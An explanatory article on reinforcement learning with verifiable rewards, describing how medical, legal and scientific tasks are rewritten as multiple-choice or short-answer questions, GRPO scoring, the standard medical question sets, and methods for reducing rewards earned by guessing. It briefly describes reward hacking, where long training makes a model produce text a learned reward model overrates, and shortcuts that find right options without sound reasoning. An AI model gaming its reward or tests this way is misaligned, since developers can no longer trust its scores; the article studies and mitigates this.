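# Turning expert tasks into checkable questions for reinforcement learning

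## Why reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use it in the later stages of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It matters most for "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The results of training depend on where the score comes from. In mathematics and programming, a program can easily produce the score by comparing the final number with the known one or running the code against a set of tests. Such checks are rarely possible in medicine, law and much of science, because there is no single correct text to compare with a doctor's advice or a lawyer's opinion. Developers who want to train on such work therefore rewrite it as questions with a fixed answer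 and discard whatever can't be rewritten that way.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers by automatically checking them against a known answer or rule. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model on people's preferences between answers and uses that model's output as the score. *Tulu 3* kept the rest of the procedure but replaced the second model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. About half of its 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with recorded answers, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this fairly small training run as a precursor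 of modern reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

### From a score to an update

A training step starts with a question and several rollouts sampled from the model. Each rollout is a complete attempt at the question, including the reasoning and the answer. Because sampling is random, the rollouts differ, and on a moderately difficult question some reach the right answer and some do not. A verifier, which is a rule or a model, then scores each rollout by deciding whether its answer matches the answer key. The answer key is the answer recorded as correct in the dataset, and it may be wrong.

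The most common way to turn those scores into a change in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others on the same question. The "advantage" of a rollout with reward r is

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the software samples 8 rollouts, and 2 of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing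 by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

Rarer outcomes in a group get larger advantages. If only 1 of the 8 rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If 7 are correct, each gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the learning signal comes from the spread of rewards within the group. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups with no spread and samples more questions until the batch is full. DAPO also uses rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which give exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

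GRPO usually applies the advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, raising or lowering all their probabilities together, within a limit on how far one update can go. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm used in some of the medical work, trains an extra network to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, neither algorithm has direct information about which steps of the reasoning were sound. A correct answer gets the full reward even if it came from a blunder or a guess. Multiple-choice questions make such spurious rewards common.

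### Who does the marking

People cannot grade the model's answers during training because there are too many. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts (attempted answers) per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

A learned reward model could keep up with that pace, but long training against one tends to produce text that the reward model scores too highly, a failure called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek used only fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic. A later stage also trained for general helpfulness, and it used reward models only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

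DeepSeek's decision to grade answers with rules then shaped its choice of questions. The answers to its 26,000 mathematics problems are all numbers, expressions or equations, and the company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 science questions are all multiple choice, and only 7.3% of them cover subjects other than physics, chemistry and biology, including health and medicine. The underlying model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so large projects, like small academic ones, also narrow the task to what they can grade. In the same report, DeepSeek called tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, an open challenge for this kind of training.

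*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes two ways that even a fixed rule can fail. The recorded answer may be wrong, or the verifier may misjudge whether a response matches it. Both problems are manageable for arithmetic but much harder to manage for questions about patients.

### What a program can compare

If the answer to a competition problem is (3 + √5)/2, a model might write it that way, as 1.5 + √5/2, or as 2.618, and a crude verifier could reject two of the three. DAPO avoided this by using a language model to rewrite the questions. Where the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, which here is 10, an integer that any program can check. This loses a little information, since the wrong answer (1 + √7)/2 also gives 10, but solving the problem still takes nearly all of the original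 work.

A woman who is 22 weeks pregnant sees a doctor after a day of burning on urination. The doctor asks about fever, back pain, allergies and earlier infections, examines her, decides which tests to order, picks a drug that is safe at this stage of pregnancy, and tells her when to come back. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an exam-question version of this case as a sample of its training data. The question gives her temperature, her pulse and the absence of tenderness over the kidneys, and the model must choose the best treatment from six options. The correct answer is E, nitrofurantoin. The reward program gives 1 if the model answers E, 0 if it answers with another letter, and −1 if the output breaks the required format.

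A program could also check the name of the drug, or whether a dose is within a permitted range. It cannot check whether the doctor would have asked the right questions, because the examiner has already put the answers in the case. It also cannot check whether the patient would have understood the advice. Zhang and colleagues call multiple choice a synthetic setting that does not capture the complexity of writing reports or talking with patients.

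A legal opinion is harder to check. Suppose a client asks whether her former employer can enforce a clause that bars her from working for a competitor. A program can check that the cited cases exist, that quotations match their sources and, if a court later decides the dispute, that the opinion predicted the winner. But two competent lawyers can write good opinions that reach opposite conclusions, and a check on the conclusion alone would fail one of them. It would also pass an opinion that reached the right conclusion by relying on a case that does not apply.

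Interpreting an experiment falls somewhere in between, because there is at least a published conclusion to compare against. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) took research papers whose titles are questions and reduced their conclusions to "yes", "no" or "maybe". One paper asks whether statins given before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. Among 221 bypass patients at one hospital, 16% of those given statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others. The abstract concludes that statin therapy "seems to reduce" the complication, so the correct answer is "yes". A program can check that word, but the one-word answer leaves out the "seems" and any discussion of whether the two groups of patients were alike to begin with. *PubMedQA* used short answers for a practical reason. Conclusions vary so much in style that asking models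 to write them out would have made the task extremely hard.

### The formats

A checkable format is a form of question whose answer a machine can score. These are the main ones:

- Multiple choice gives a stem (the text of the question) and a list of options, one of them the key and the rest distractors, and the program compares a letter.
- Short answer asks for a word or phrase, such as the name of a disease, and needs a verifier that recognizes the same answer in different wordings.
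- Exact match accepts only the recorded string or number, sometimes with a stated tolerance for numbers.
- A ranked list asks for several candidates in order, as in a differential diagnosis (the ranked set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings), and the score depends on where the recorded answer appears.
- A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for an open answer; a judge, usually another model, marks each as met or unmet, and a program adds up the score.

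Multiple choice dominates, largely because examination boards have been producing it for decades.

### The standard question sets

Six collections turn up again and again in this work, some as training material and some only as tests.

MedQA is the usual starting point in medicine. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical licensing examinations and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Many of the American questions are short case histories like that of the pregnant woman. To comply with copyright rules, they deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland Chinese question. Most researchers therefore use a four-option version, though Zhang and colleagues trained on the five-option original. The American part comes already divided, with 10,178 questions for training and 1,273 for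 testing.

MedMCQA is far larger than MedQA, and its questions are far shorter, averaging about a dozen words. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) took them from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The training set consists of mock tests, and the evaluation questions come from real exam papers. Both collections are still in use. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes MedMCQA and the American part of MedQA.

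PubMedQA, the source of the statin question, has 1,000 items labelled by two medically trained annotators, plus a much larger pool of unlabelled and automatically generated items.

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) created *MedXpertQA* because models were scoring too well on the older question sets. They began with 37,543 questions, many from American specialty board exams, and removed those that people or models found easy. Language models then rephrased the remaining questions and added more wrong answer choices, and licensed physicians reviewed the result. About 2,000 of the final questions include images.

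MMLU-Pro covers 14 disciplines, including law, health, physics and engineering. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built it from MMLU, an older four-option test, and several science collections. They raised the number of options to as many as ten.

GPQA consists of questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its Diamond subset keeps only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

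| Question set | Field | Questions | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (American part) | Medicine | 12,723 | One of four options, more in the original |
| MedMCQA | Medicine | 193,155 | One of four options |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 1,000 with expert labels | Yes, no or maybe |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist medicine | 4,460 | One of ten options, or five with images |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 disciplines | 12,032 | One of up to ten options |
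| GPQA | Biology, physics, chemistry | 448, of which 198 in Diamond | One of four options |

Law appears only as one discipline within MMLU-Pro. Several datasets also exclude material that did not suit the format, and with it a good deal of what makes expert work difficult. MedMCQA leaves out questions with no best answer, PubMedQA leaves out questions on which its two annotators still disagreed after discussion, and MMLU-Pro's reviewers removed proofs and open-ended questions.

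### The order of work

A developer who wants more than existing examinations offer has to solve a series of problems, and solving one usually creates the next. The first is to rewrite an open task as a question with one recordable answer. If the question is multiple choice, the model will sometimes be rewarded for guessing, so the training has to be designed to stop rewarding guesses. Without answer options, software has to determine whether responses such as "bladder infection" and "acute cystitis" are the same answer.

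Existing exams contain a limited number of questions, so developers use models to generate more from textbooks and papers, then select the ones that a verifier can mark and a model can sometimes solve. Some of the answer keys will be wrong and need correcting. The wording or options of some questions will reveal the answer (leakage), and other questions will already have been in the model's earlier training data (contamination). Where experts disagree or the evidence is unsettled, a single answer key misrepresents the subject, so the reward has to allow for uncertainty. Tasks with no fixed answer need a rubric. Developers still have to find out whether training on these questions makes a model better at the expert tasks they replaced, such as a consultation, an opinion or an interpretation.

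## Rewriting an open expert task as a checkable question

To turn an expert task into a question a program can mark, a question writer names the decision the expert faces, finds the part of it that has a settled answer, chooses a format, writes the question, and records what she left out. The last step is easy to skip, but without that record nobody can tell later which parts of the task the training didn't cover.

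### A diagnosis, a charge and an experiment

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department ten days after a knee replacement. He is suddenly short of breath, it hurts to breathe in, and one calf is swollen. The doctor has to decide which scan to order and whether to start a blood thinner before the result comes back. The drug could stop a clot from killing him, but it could also make the new knee bleed, so two good doctors might disagree about giving it. They would agree on the diagnosis once a scan had shown a clot in his lung, so the question should ask for the diagnosis. The answer can be short because "pulmonary embolism" has few other names. The question writer gives the operation, the symptoms, the pulse and the oxygen level, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. She leaves out the scan result, which the doctor did not have at the time and which would give the answer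 away. She also lists what the question no longer tests, including choosing the scan, deciding on the blood thinner, and noticing the swollen calf, which the question now mentions.

A program could usually check an answer about a legal dispute against the charge, the statute or the outcome. Suppose a man in London walks through the unlocked back door of a closed shop, picks up a laptop, shoves the owner, who has come to check on the noise, and sells the laptop the next day. His lawyer has to advise him how to plead. The charge is a safer answer key than the outcome, because the verdict the court records also depends on witnesses and evidence that a summary of the facts leaves out. Entering a building as a trespasser and stealing from it is burglary under section 9 of the Theft Act 1968.

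The shove could make the crime robbery, depending on whether the man was still stealing when he used force and whether he used it to steal or only to get away. So the writer deletes the shove and asks for the most serious offence the man committed, because "theft" would also be a correct answer to "What offence did he commit?" The answer key is now "burglary", but the question no longer includes the issue the lawyer would have spent most of her time on.

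For a scientific finding, take a classic experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally makes large amounts of its lactose-digesting enzyme only when lactose is present. Biologists found that cells with a broken copy of a gene called *lacI* made the enzyme all the time. A researcher who sees this has to decide what it means and what to try next. The direction of the change is settled, so the rewritten question can be whether breaking *lacI* makes the amount of enzyme rise, fall or stay the same in cells grown without lactose. The correct answer is that it rises. A numeric answer would be harder to guess, but the size of the rise varies with the strain and the growth conditions, so no single number would be right. The rewritten question leaves out the interpretation. The result could mean that *lacI* makes a molecule that switches off production of the enzyme, or that the mutant cells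 produce their own trigger, and biologists needed a further experiment to decide.

### From 192,000 exam questions to 40,000

Writing questions like this by hand is slow, but exams already contain hundreds of thousands of questions that need only some rewriting. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) therefore started from exam questions in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. Newer models have long overtaken their December 2024 model, but the paper describes the rewriting in unusual detail and includes the prompts.

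Chen and colleagues collected 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedMCQA and the American part of MedQA. MedQA has only about 10,000 such questions, so roughly 95% must have come from MedMCQA, the Indian collection, whose questions are very short. They first filtered for difficulty, deleting short questions and those that three small models (Gemma2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) all answered correctly.

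The second filter was meant to keep only questions with a unique answer. They deleted questions that asked for the incorrect option or had several correct options, then prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for remaining problems and label each question "Pass", "Too Simple", "Ambiguous Answer" or "Not Reformulatable".

GPT-4o then rewrote the questions that passed, using a prompt with instructions to produce an open question aimed at the same point as the original and a standard answer concise enough for precise matching. It returned only the new question and answer, so the pipeline kept no record of what the original options had contributed.

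About one in five questions remained, 40,000 in all. The researchers used half to produce worked examples of long reasoning, which the model learned to imitate, and the other half for reinforcement learning with PPO. GPT-4o was the verifier because medical conditions have many names. The researchers also mixed in 4,000 questions in their original multiple-choice form to help the model generalize.

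The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.9% across seven sets of biomedical test questions, compared with 55.4% for the Llama model it started from and 59.8% before the reinforcement learning stage. At 70 billion parameters the gain was smaller, from 70.3% to 73.4%. These figures measure the effect of the whole recipe, including GPT-4o's worked examples, so they are weak evidence about the rewriting itself. Chen and colleagues report that training on the original multiple-choice questions raised the 8B model's MedQA score only from 58.7% to 60.0%. But that run used no reinforcement learning and trained the model to output the correct option without reasoning, so it isn't a fair test of the format. Later medical experiments compare original, converted and redesigned questions more directly.

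### An answer at the wrong level of detail

The paper's worked example shows what can go wrong when the answer options are removed. A 51-year-old man has had two months of worsening fatigue and breathlessness on exertion. A recording of his heart's electrical activity shows an "irregularly irregular" rhythm without P waves, the small bumps that normally come before each beat. His heart is enlarged, there are shadows on both lungs, and the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out only 40% of its blood with each beat. The task is to name the most likely cause of his "cardiac condition". The answer key is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a long-lasting fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers.

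An irregularly irregular rhythm with no P waves is the textbook description of atrial fibrillation, and many doctors would give that answer. It is unclear whether they would be right, because the answer key is "supraventricular tachycardia" and that term has two uses. In the broad sense, it covers any fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers, so it includes fast atrial fibrillation, and the doctors' answer is more precise than the key. But cardiologists often exclude atrial fibrillation from the term, in which case the key contradicts the findings. The rewritten question also gives no heart rate, so it doesn't establish that the rhythm is fast.

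This would matter much less in a multiple-choice exam, because the candidate can see from the options what kind of answer the examiner wants and pick the one that fits best, even if she would have put it differently. Without options, the question itself has to specify how detailed the answer should be. "Which specific heart rhythm disorder most likely weakened this patient's heart?" is specific enough, with atrial fibrillation as the correct answer.

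The mismatch matters for training because Chen and colleagues use the case to illustrate how GPT-4o revises its reasoning until the verifier accepts the answer. A verifier that accepts only the key's wording will push the model from the more specific answer towards the vaguer one. A lenient verifier might accept both, but then it needs a limit on how far an answer can differ from the key.

### Stems that need their options

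Other questions make no sense without their options. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, give the example "Which of the following ways we can file taxes?" To convert multiple-choice questions, they delete the options, discard any question that is incomplete without them, and keep only those whose answer has ten words or fewer, because their verifier compares strings exactly. This limit allows answers such as the name of a disease or a statute but excludes almost any answer that contains a reason.

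Akter and colleagues tested the conversion by training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, once on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions and once with every question in open form. The all-open version averaged 56.87 over seven tests and the mixed version 55.66, a difference of 1.21 points. They attribute the gain to eliminating lucky guesses. That may be right, but the gain averaged only 0.78 points on the five general tests and 2.30 on the two mathematics tests. One of the mathematics tests has just 40 problems, so two more correct answers on it would be enough to produce the whole mathematics gain.

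How many questions survive the removal of their options? Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used a language model to check 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 900 from MMMU, a college-level test with images. Only 48.9% and 44.1% could stand alone. When they checked samples by hand, the error rates were between 2% and 4%. Four kinds of stem failed:

- stems that refer to the options, such as "Which of the following...";
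- unfinished sentences that an option is supposed to complete;
- requests for an opinion;
- questions with several good answers, of which the exam happened to list only one.

The last kind is probably the most dangerous in expert work, because the stem reads well. For example, a model could correctly answer "Name a drug that can cause this rash" with a different drug from the one in the answer key.

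To avoid discarding half the material, Liu and colleagues built ReVeL, which rewrites each question according to the type of answer it needs. If the answer is a number, the new question states the units and the form of the answer. One engineering problem, for example, now asks for two numbers separated by a comma, with the power in kilowatts. If the answer is a name or a date, ReVeL lists the acceptable variants, so that "BMW", "BMW AG" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke" all count. A language model marks short descriptive answers. "Goya created this work while" becomes "Goya created this work while holding what professional position?", and the answer is court painter to the king of Spain.

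Some questions make sense only with their options, so the rewrite keeps the options. ReVeL turns each option into a statement, and the model marks each one true or false. A model guessing at random has a 1 in 32 chance of marking all five statements correctly, compared with 1 in 5 when picking a letter. But the original question had exactly one correct option, and a model that learns this can again guess with a 1 in 5 chance of being right. Current models don't seem to rely on that pattern. When Liu and colleagues gave seven models questions in this form, 63% to 86% of the wrong answers marked more than one statement true.

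Rules can mark 72% to 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the collection. The figure is highest for EMMA, a set of physics and chemistry questions with images, where half the questions are true-or-false lists. Liu and colleagues put questions about chemical structures into this form to avoid relying on a language model's judgement of chemistry. A good part of the questions that ReVeL makes checkable therefore still show the model the answer options.

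Strong models also do worse on the rewritten versions. GPT-5's score fell from 84.6% to 67.6% on MMLU-Pro and from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU. Some of the drop occurs because models get fewer answers right by guessing or by using hints in the options, but the new format is also stricter, since one wrong mark in a true-or-false list fails the whole question.

### Training on the converted questions

Liu and colleagues converted 20,000 training questions. For a controlled comparison, they used the roughly 5,000 from one collection, ViRL, to train two small models that take both images and text as input, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They trained one copy of each model on the original questions and another on the rewritten ones, both with GRPO. The scores are averages over four test collections, each used in its original multiple-choice form and in ReVeL's open form.

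| Model | Training | Multiple-choice score (%) | Open score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 36.6 | 21.3 |
| 3B | Original multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 |
| 3B | Rewritten by ReVeL | 40.7 | 28.0 |
| 7B | None | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| 7B | Original multiple choice | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| 7B | Rewritten by ReVeL | 46.8 | 34.0 |

The paper's headline gain of about six points on open questions comes from comparing training on the rewritten questions with no training. The gain over multiple-choice training is larger, at 8.3 points for the 3B model and 9.3 for the 7B model. Training on multiple choice made both models worse at open questions than they were before training, while the 7B model trained on the rewritten questions lost only one point on multiple choice.

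Some of the gain is probably practice with the format, because ReVeL also produced the open tests. The 3B model's biggest improvement over multiple-choice training was on EMMA, from 3.1% to 18.6%, where half the questions are true-or-false lists. But both models also improved on the other three collections, where lists make up only 13% to 20% of the questions, so format alone is a less convincing explanation there. Another run also suggests that format isn't the full explanation. When Liu and colleagues added ViRL's own open questions to the multiple-choice training, the 7B model recovered to 29.5% on the open tests, still well short of 34.0%. These results don't show what would happen with longer answers, since even the "open" questions have short recorded answers.

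### What developers do with multiple choice

Reports from companies that train large models disagree about using multiple-choice questions. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the strictest policy. Its developers excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions because a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning and earn a spurious reward. They also removed any remaining general question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. Most multiple-choice questions would fail this test too, since eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸).

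Instead of discarding these questions, ByteDance rewrote them as fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to prevent guessing (*Seed1.5-Thinking*, 2025). Cleaning and conversion reduced several hundred thousand problems to 100,000. More than 80% of the original problems were in mathematics, so this example provides little evidence about converting questions in medicine or law. ByteDance attributes most of its model's high score on GPQA, the specialist science test, to mathematical training rather than additional science data.

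The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar conversion for a model that also reads images, followed by the removal of prompts that contain several questions or have a complex phrase as the answer. *UloRL* (2025), which presents a method for training on very long outputs, converts even proofs to short answers. It also deletes problems with several parts, because a model may solve every part but omit one from its final summary, and the verifier would then mark the whole attempt wrong. Both rules would exclude a clinical case that asks for a diagnosis, a test and a treatment.

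Conversion can also produce additional questions. *FEVO* (2025), on training a model for finance, describes turning the different options of one question into several new open questions. For example, a question about which of four bonds has the highest yield could become four questions that each ask for the yield of one bond. After filtering, 32,000 questions remained. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses the simplest method, deleting the distractors from a multiple-choice set called ExamQA. The researchers had found no large collection of open questions with objective answers across many school and university subjects.

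DeepSeek kept its science questions as multiple choice so that assessment would be objective and consistent, according to the data appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*. Each question has four to eight options, so a random guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the questions, biology 30.7% and physics 15.5%.

These policies reflect different views of which error is worse. DeepSeek accepted that some lucky guesses would be rewarded so that its verifier would only have to compare letters. ByteDance removed the options, so it needed a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Moonshot avoided the guessing problem by excluding multiple-choice questions, which is easier for a company with plenty of mathematics problems than for one that wants to train on medical exams.

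### Turning open tasks into choices

Some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter or a short story, can be done better or worse but have no short answer for a verifier to match. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds answer options to such tasks, whereas ReVeL removes options from existing questions. Its method, VMR-RLVR, uses existing datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. The model sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 for picking the rejected one.

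The researchers, from the Chinese company Baidu, built about 20,000 such questions. Training on these alone taught the model to give very short responses, probably because each answer is a single letter. To prevent this, they added a small amount of ordinary training in which the model writes full responses and a learned reward model scores them. This part used 5% of another set of about 20,000 prompts and counted for a tenth as much in the training objective. The method therefore still relies on a reward model, though much less than usual.

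Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 over seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following after training with VMR-RLVR. The same model averaged 37.47, or 3.29 points less, after reinforcement learning with the reward model alone on the full set of general prompts, and 32.66 before either kind of training. The two runs used the same number of training samples but mostly different prompts, and VMR-RLVR also learned from the preference labels.

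When both runs used prompts from the same source, the advantage shrank to 1.75 points. It was 2.30 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and only 0.50 for a 14-billion-parameter model without built-in reasoning. The preference labels alone don't explain the result, because direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, reached only 33.77 when trained on the same data.

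The average combines tests with different scales, and two of them account for most of the 3.29-point gain. AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test, contributes nearly half, with its score rising from 28.78 to 39.41, and a creative writing test contributes another quarter.

The same method could in principle apply to expert work. A developer could show a model two discharge letters or two legal opinions and reward it for choosing the one that specialists preferred. None of the seven tests does this. The model would also be practising judging documents more than writing them, and it could get the full reward half the time by picking at random.

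## Training on multiple-choice questions without rewarding guesses

Lucky guesses also earn reward on exam questions with four or five options, though less often than on a choice between two documents. Converting these questions to short-answer format discards the wrong options that examiners wrote with care. The alternative is to keep the options and lower the expected reward for guessing.

### How many rewards go to guesses

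Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, divide a model's attempts at a question into those with sound reasoning and those with flawed reasoning. They write the chance that a flawed attempt still ends on the correct option as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options, including the correct one. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much of the choice is pure guesswork. The chance of picking the correct option for a systematic reason other than solving the problem, for instance because the distractors look implausible, is s. Multiplying the expression by the share of attempts with flawed reasoning gives the spurious reward rate, the share of all attempts that earn an undeserved reward.

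Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts, always picks the right option when it does, and guesses at random in the other 70% (so λ = 1). With four options, 17.5% of its attempts (70% × 1/4) are lucky guesses. It earns a reward in 47.5% of attempts, so 37% of its rewards (17.5/47.5) are spurious. If it can rule out two of the four options at a glance, its guesses are right half the time and the spurious share rises to 54%. With ten options and none ruled out, the share is 19%.

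Adding answer options shrinks only the λ/n term of the formula. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, going from four options to ten lowers a flawed attempt's chance of success from 42.5% to 35%, and the spurious share of rewards from 50% to 45%.

Lucky guesses do less harm than a shortcut that reliably finds the right option. Training compares attempts with one another, so its effect depends on how much more often sound reasoning earns the reward than flawed reasoning does. With four options, sound reasoning earns it 100% of the time and blind guessing 25%. Lucky guesses add noise, but they don't consistently favour any particular flawed method. A reliable shortcut earns the reward repeatedly, so training strengthens it. As the shortcut's success rate s approaches 1, the model gains nothing by reasoning instead.

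### More options or better distractors

Guo and colleagues tested both parts of the formula on MMLU-Pro. They took 9,417 questions with ten options each and deleted wrong options at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each of the five versions, including the original, and tested every trained model on all five. They also did a shorter run with the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

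| Model | Options in training | Two-option test (%) | Ten-option test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.8 | 67.9 |

Models did best when the test had as many options as the training questions, with small exceptions for Qwen2-7B. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen2-7B scored 58.9% after two-option training and 58.8% after ten-option training, even though a random guess is five times as likely to be right with two options as with ten. Llama gained from training with more options, but its average score peaked at six.

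Part of this mismatch probably arises because the models learn to prefer certain letters. When Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over A to J, the models trained on two options still strongly favoured A and B, the only letters rewarded in training. The simplest remedy is to mix questions with different numbers of options, which brought Llama to within 0.1 points of its best average and Qwen2-7B to within 0.5. If the developer knows the format of the test, they can also use a model to write extra distractors to match it. Expanding two-option questions to ten this way fully made up the difference for Qwen2-7B (50.7%) but not for Llama (56.1%).

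Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to guess, since a blind guess is right half the time. *Lingshu* (2025), a paper on a medical model that reads images and text, describes cutting these questions to 5% of the reinforcement learning data to reduce the bias they caused.

To test distractor quality separately, Guo and colleagues went back to two-option questions and varied which distractor they kept. They had a model answer each question eight times and counted how often it chose each distractor. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 49.4% after training with the least tempting distractor, 52.4% with a random one and 53.2% with the most tempting. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%, respectively.

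Avoiding weak distractors seems to matter much more than finding the strongest one, although Guo and colleagues conclude that strong distractors are critical. Compared with a random distractor, the weakest one lowered scores by 3 to 7 points, while the strongest raised them by less than 1. Even with the strongest distractor, Llama scored more than 5 points lower than it did after ten-option training.

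Giveaways seem to do so much damage because they make the questions too easy. In the training records, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every attempt rose quickly when the distractors were weak, and the model learns nothing from such questions under GRPO. Its responses also became shorter, presumably because it no longer needed much reasoning to find the answer.

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards directly. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the reasoning behind each answer was sound, and people checked its judgements. Going from two options to ten reduced the spurious rate from 0.241 to 0.095 of attempts, and redesigning the distractors of four-option questions reduced it from 0.260 to 0.110. If blind guessing caused all the spurious rewards, having five times as many options should have cut the rate to a fifth, or about 0.05. Solving the formula for the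 two measured rates, on the assumption that only n changed, gives a contribution of about 0.06 from s. By this rough estimate, more than half of the spurious rewards that remain with ten options come from shortcuts, which adding options won't remove.

### Building distractors from a model's own mistakes

The redesign method is called Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC). It leaves the stem and the correct answer alone and works on the distractors:

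1. The model that is going to be trained answers the question several times, giving only a letter. Distractors that it never picks lose their place.
2. A generator, by default Qwen2.5-32B, writes new distractors for the empty places.
3. The first model answers the question again with the new options. A new distractor stays only if the model picks it at least once.
4. When every place is full, the generator writes one challenger per round. The challenger replaces the weakest distractor if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
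5. After seven rounds, the software keeps the version with the most working distractors, choosing the one with the lowest pass rate if several tie. Any places still empty go back to original distractors.

A language model also does a separate check, rejecting new options that mean the same as the correct answer. For about 10,000 MedQA questions, the whole procedure took about an hour and a half on eight high-end processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

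Guo and colleagues trained on MedQA and averaged scores over five medical tests: MedQA, MedXpertQA, PubMedQA, the health questions in MMLU-Pro, and the clinical questions in SuperGPQA, a graduate-level collection. They compared IDC with training on the original questions and with three ways of converting them to short-answer questions.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
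| None | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Unsuitable questions removed, then options deleted | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten as short-answer questions by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Distractors redesigned with IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are over models with no reinforcement learning. The gains are 1.73 and 2.45 points over training on the original questions, and 1.73 and 0.99 points over the best conversion. Four of the five tests are multiple choice, which favours the methods that kept the options.

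The exception, PubMedQA, fits that explanation. It asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", and Llama scored 77.6% on it after IDC, below the 78.8% it reached with rewritten questions and slightly below its 78.0% without any training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the change of format. Qwen2-7B, which is less sensitive to format, got its best PubMedQA score, 74.0%, after IDC.

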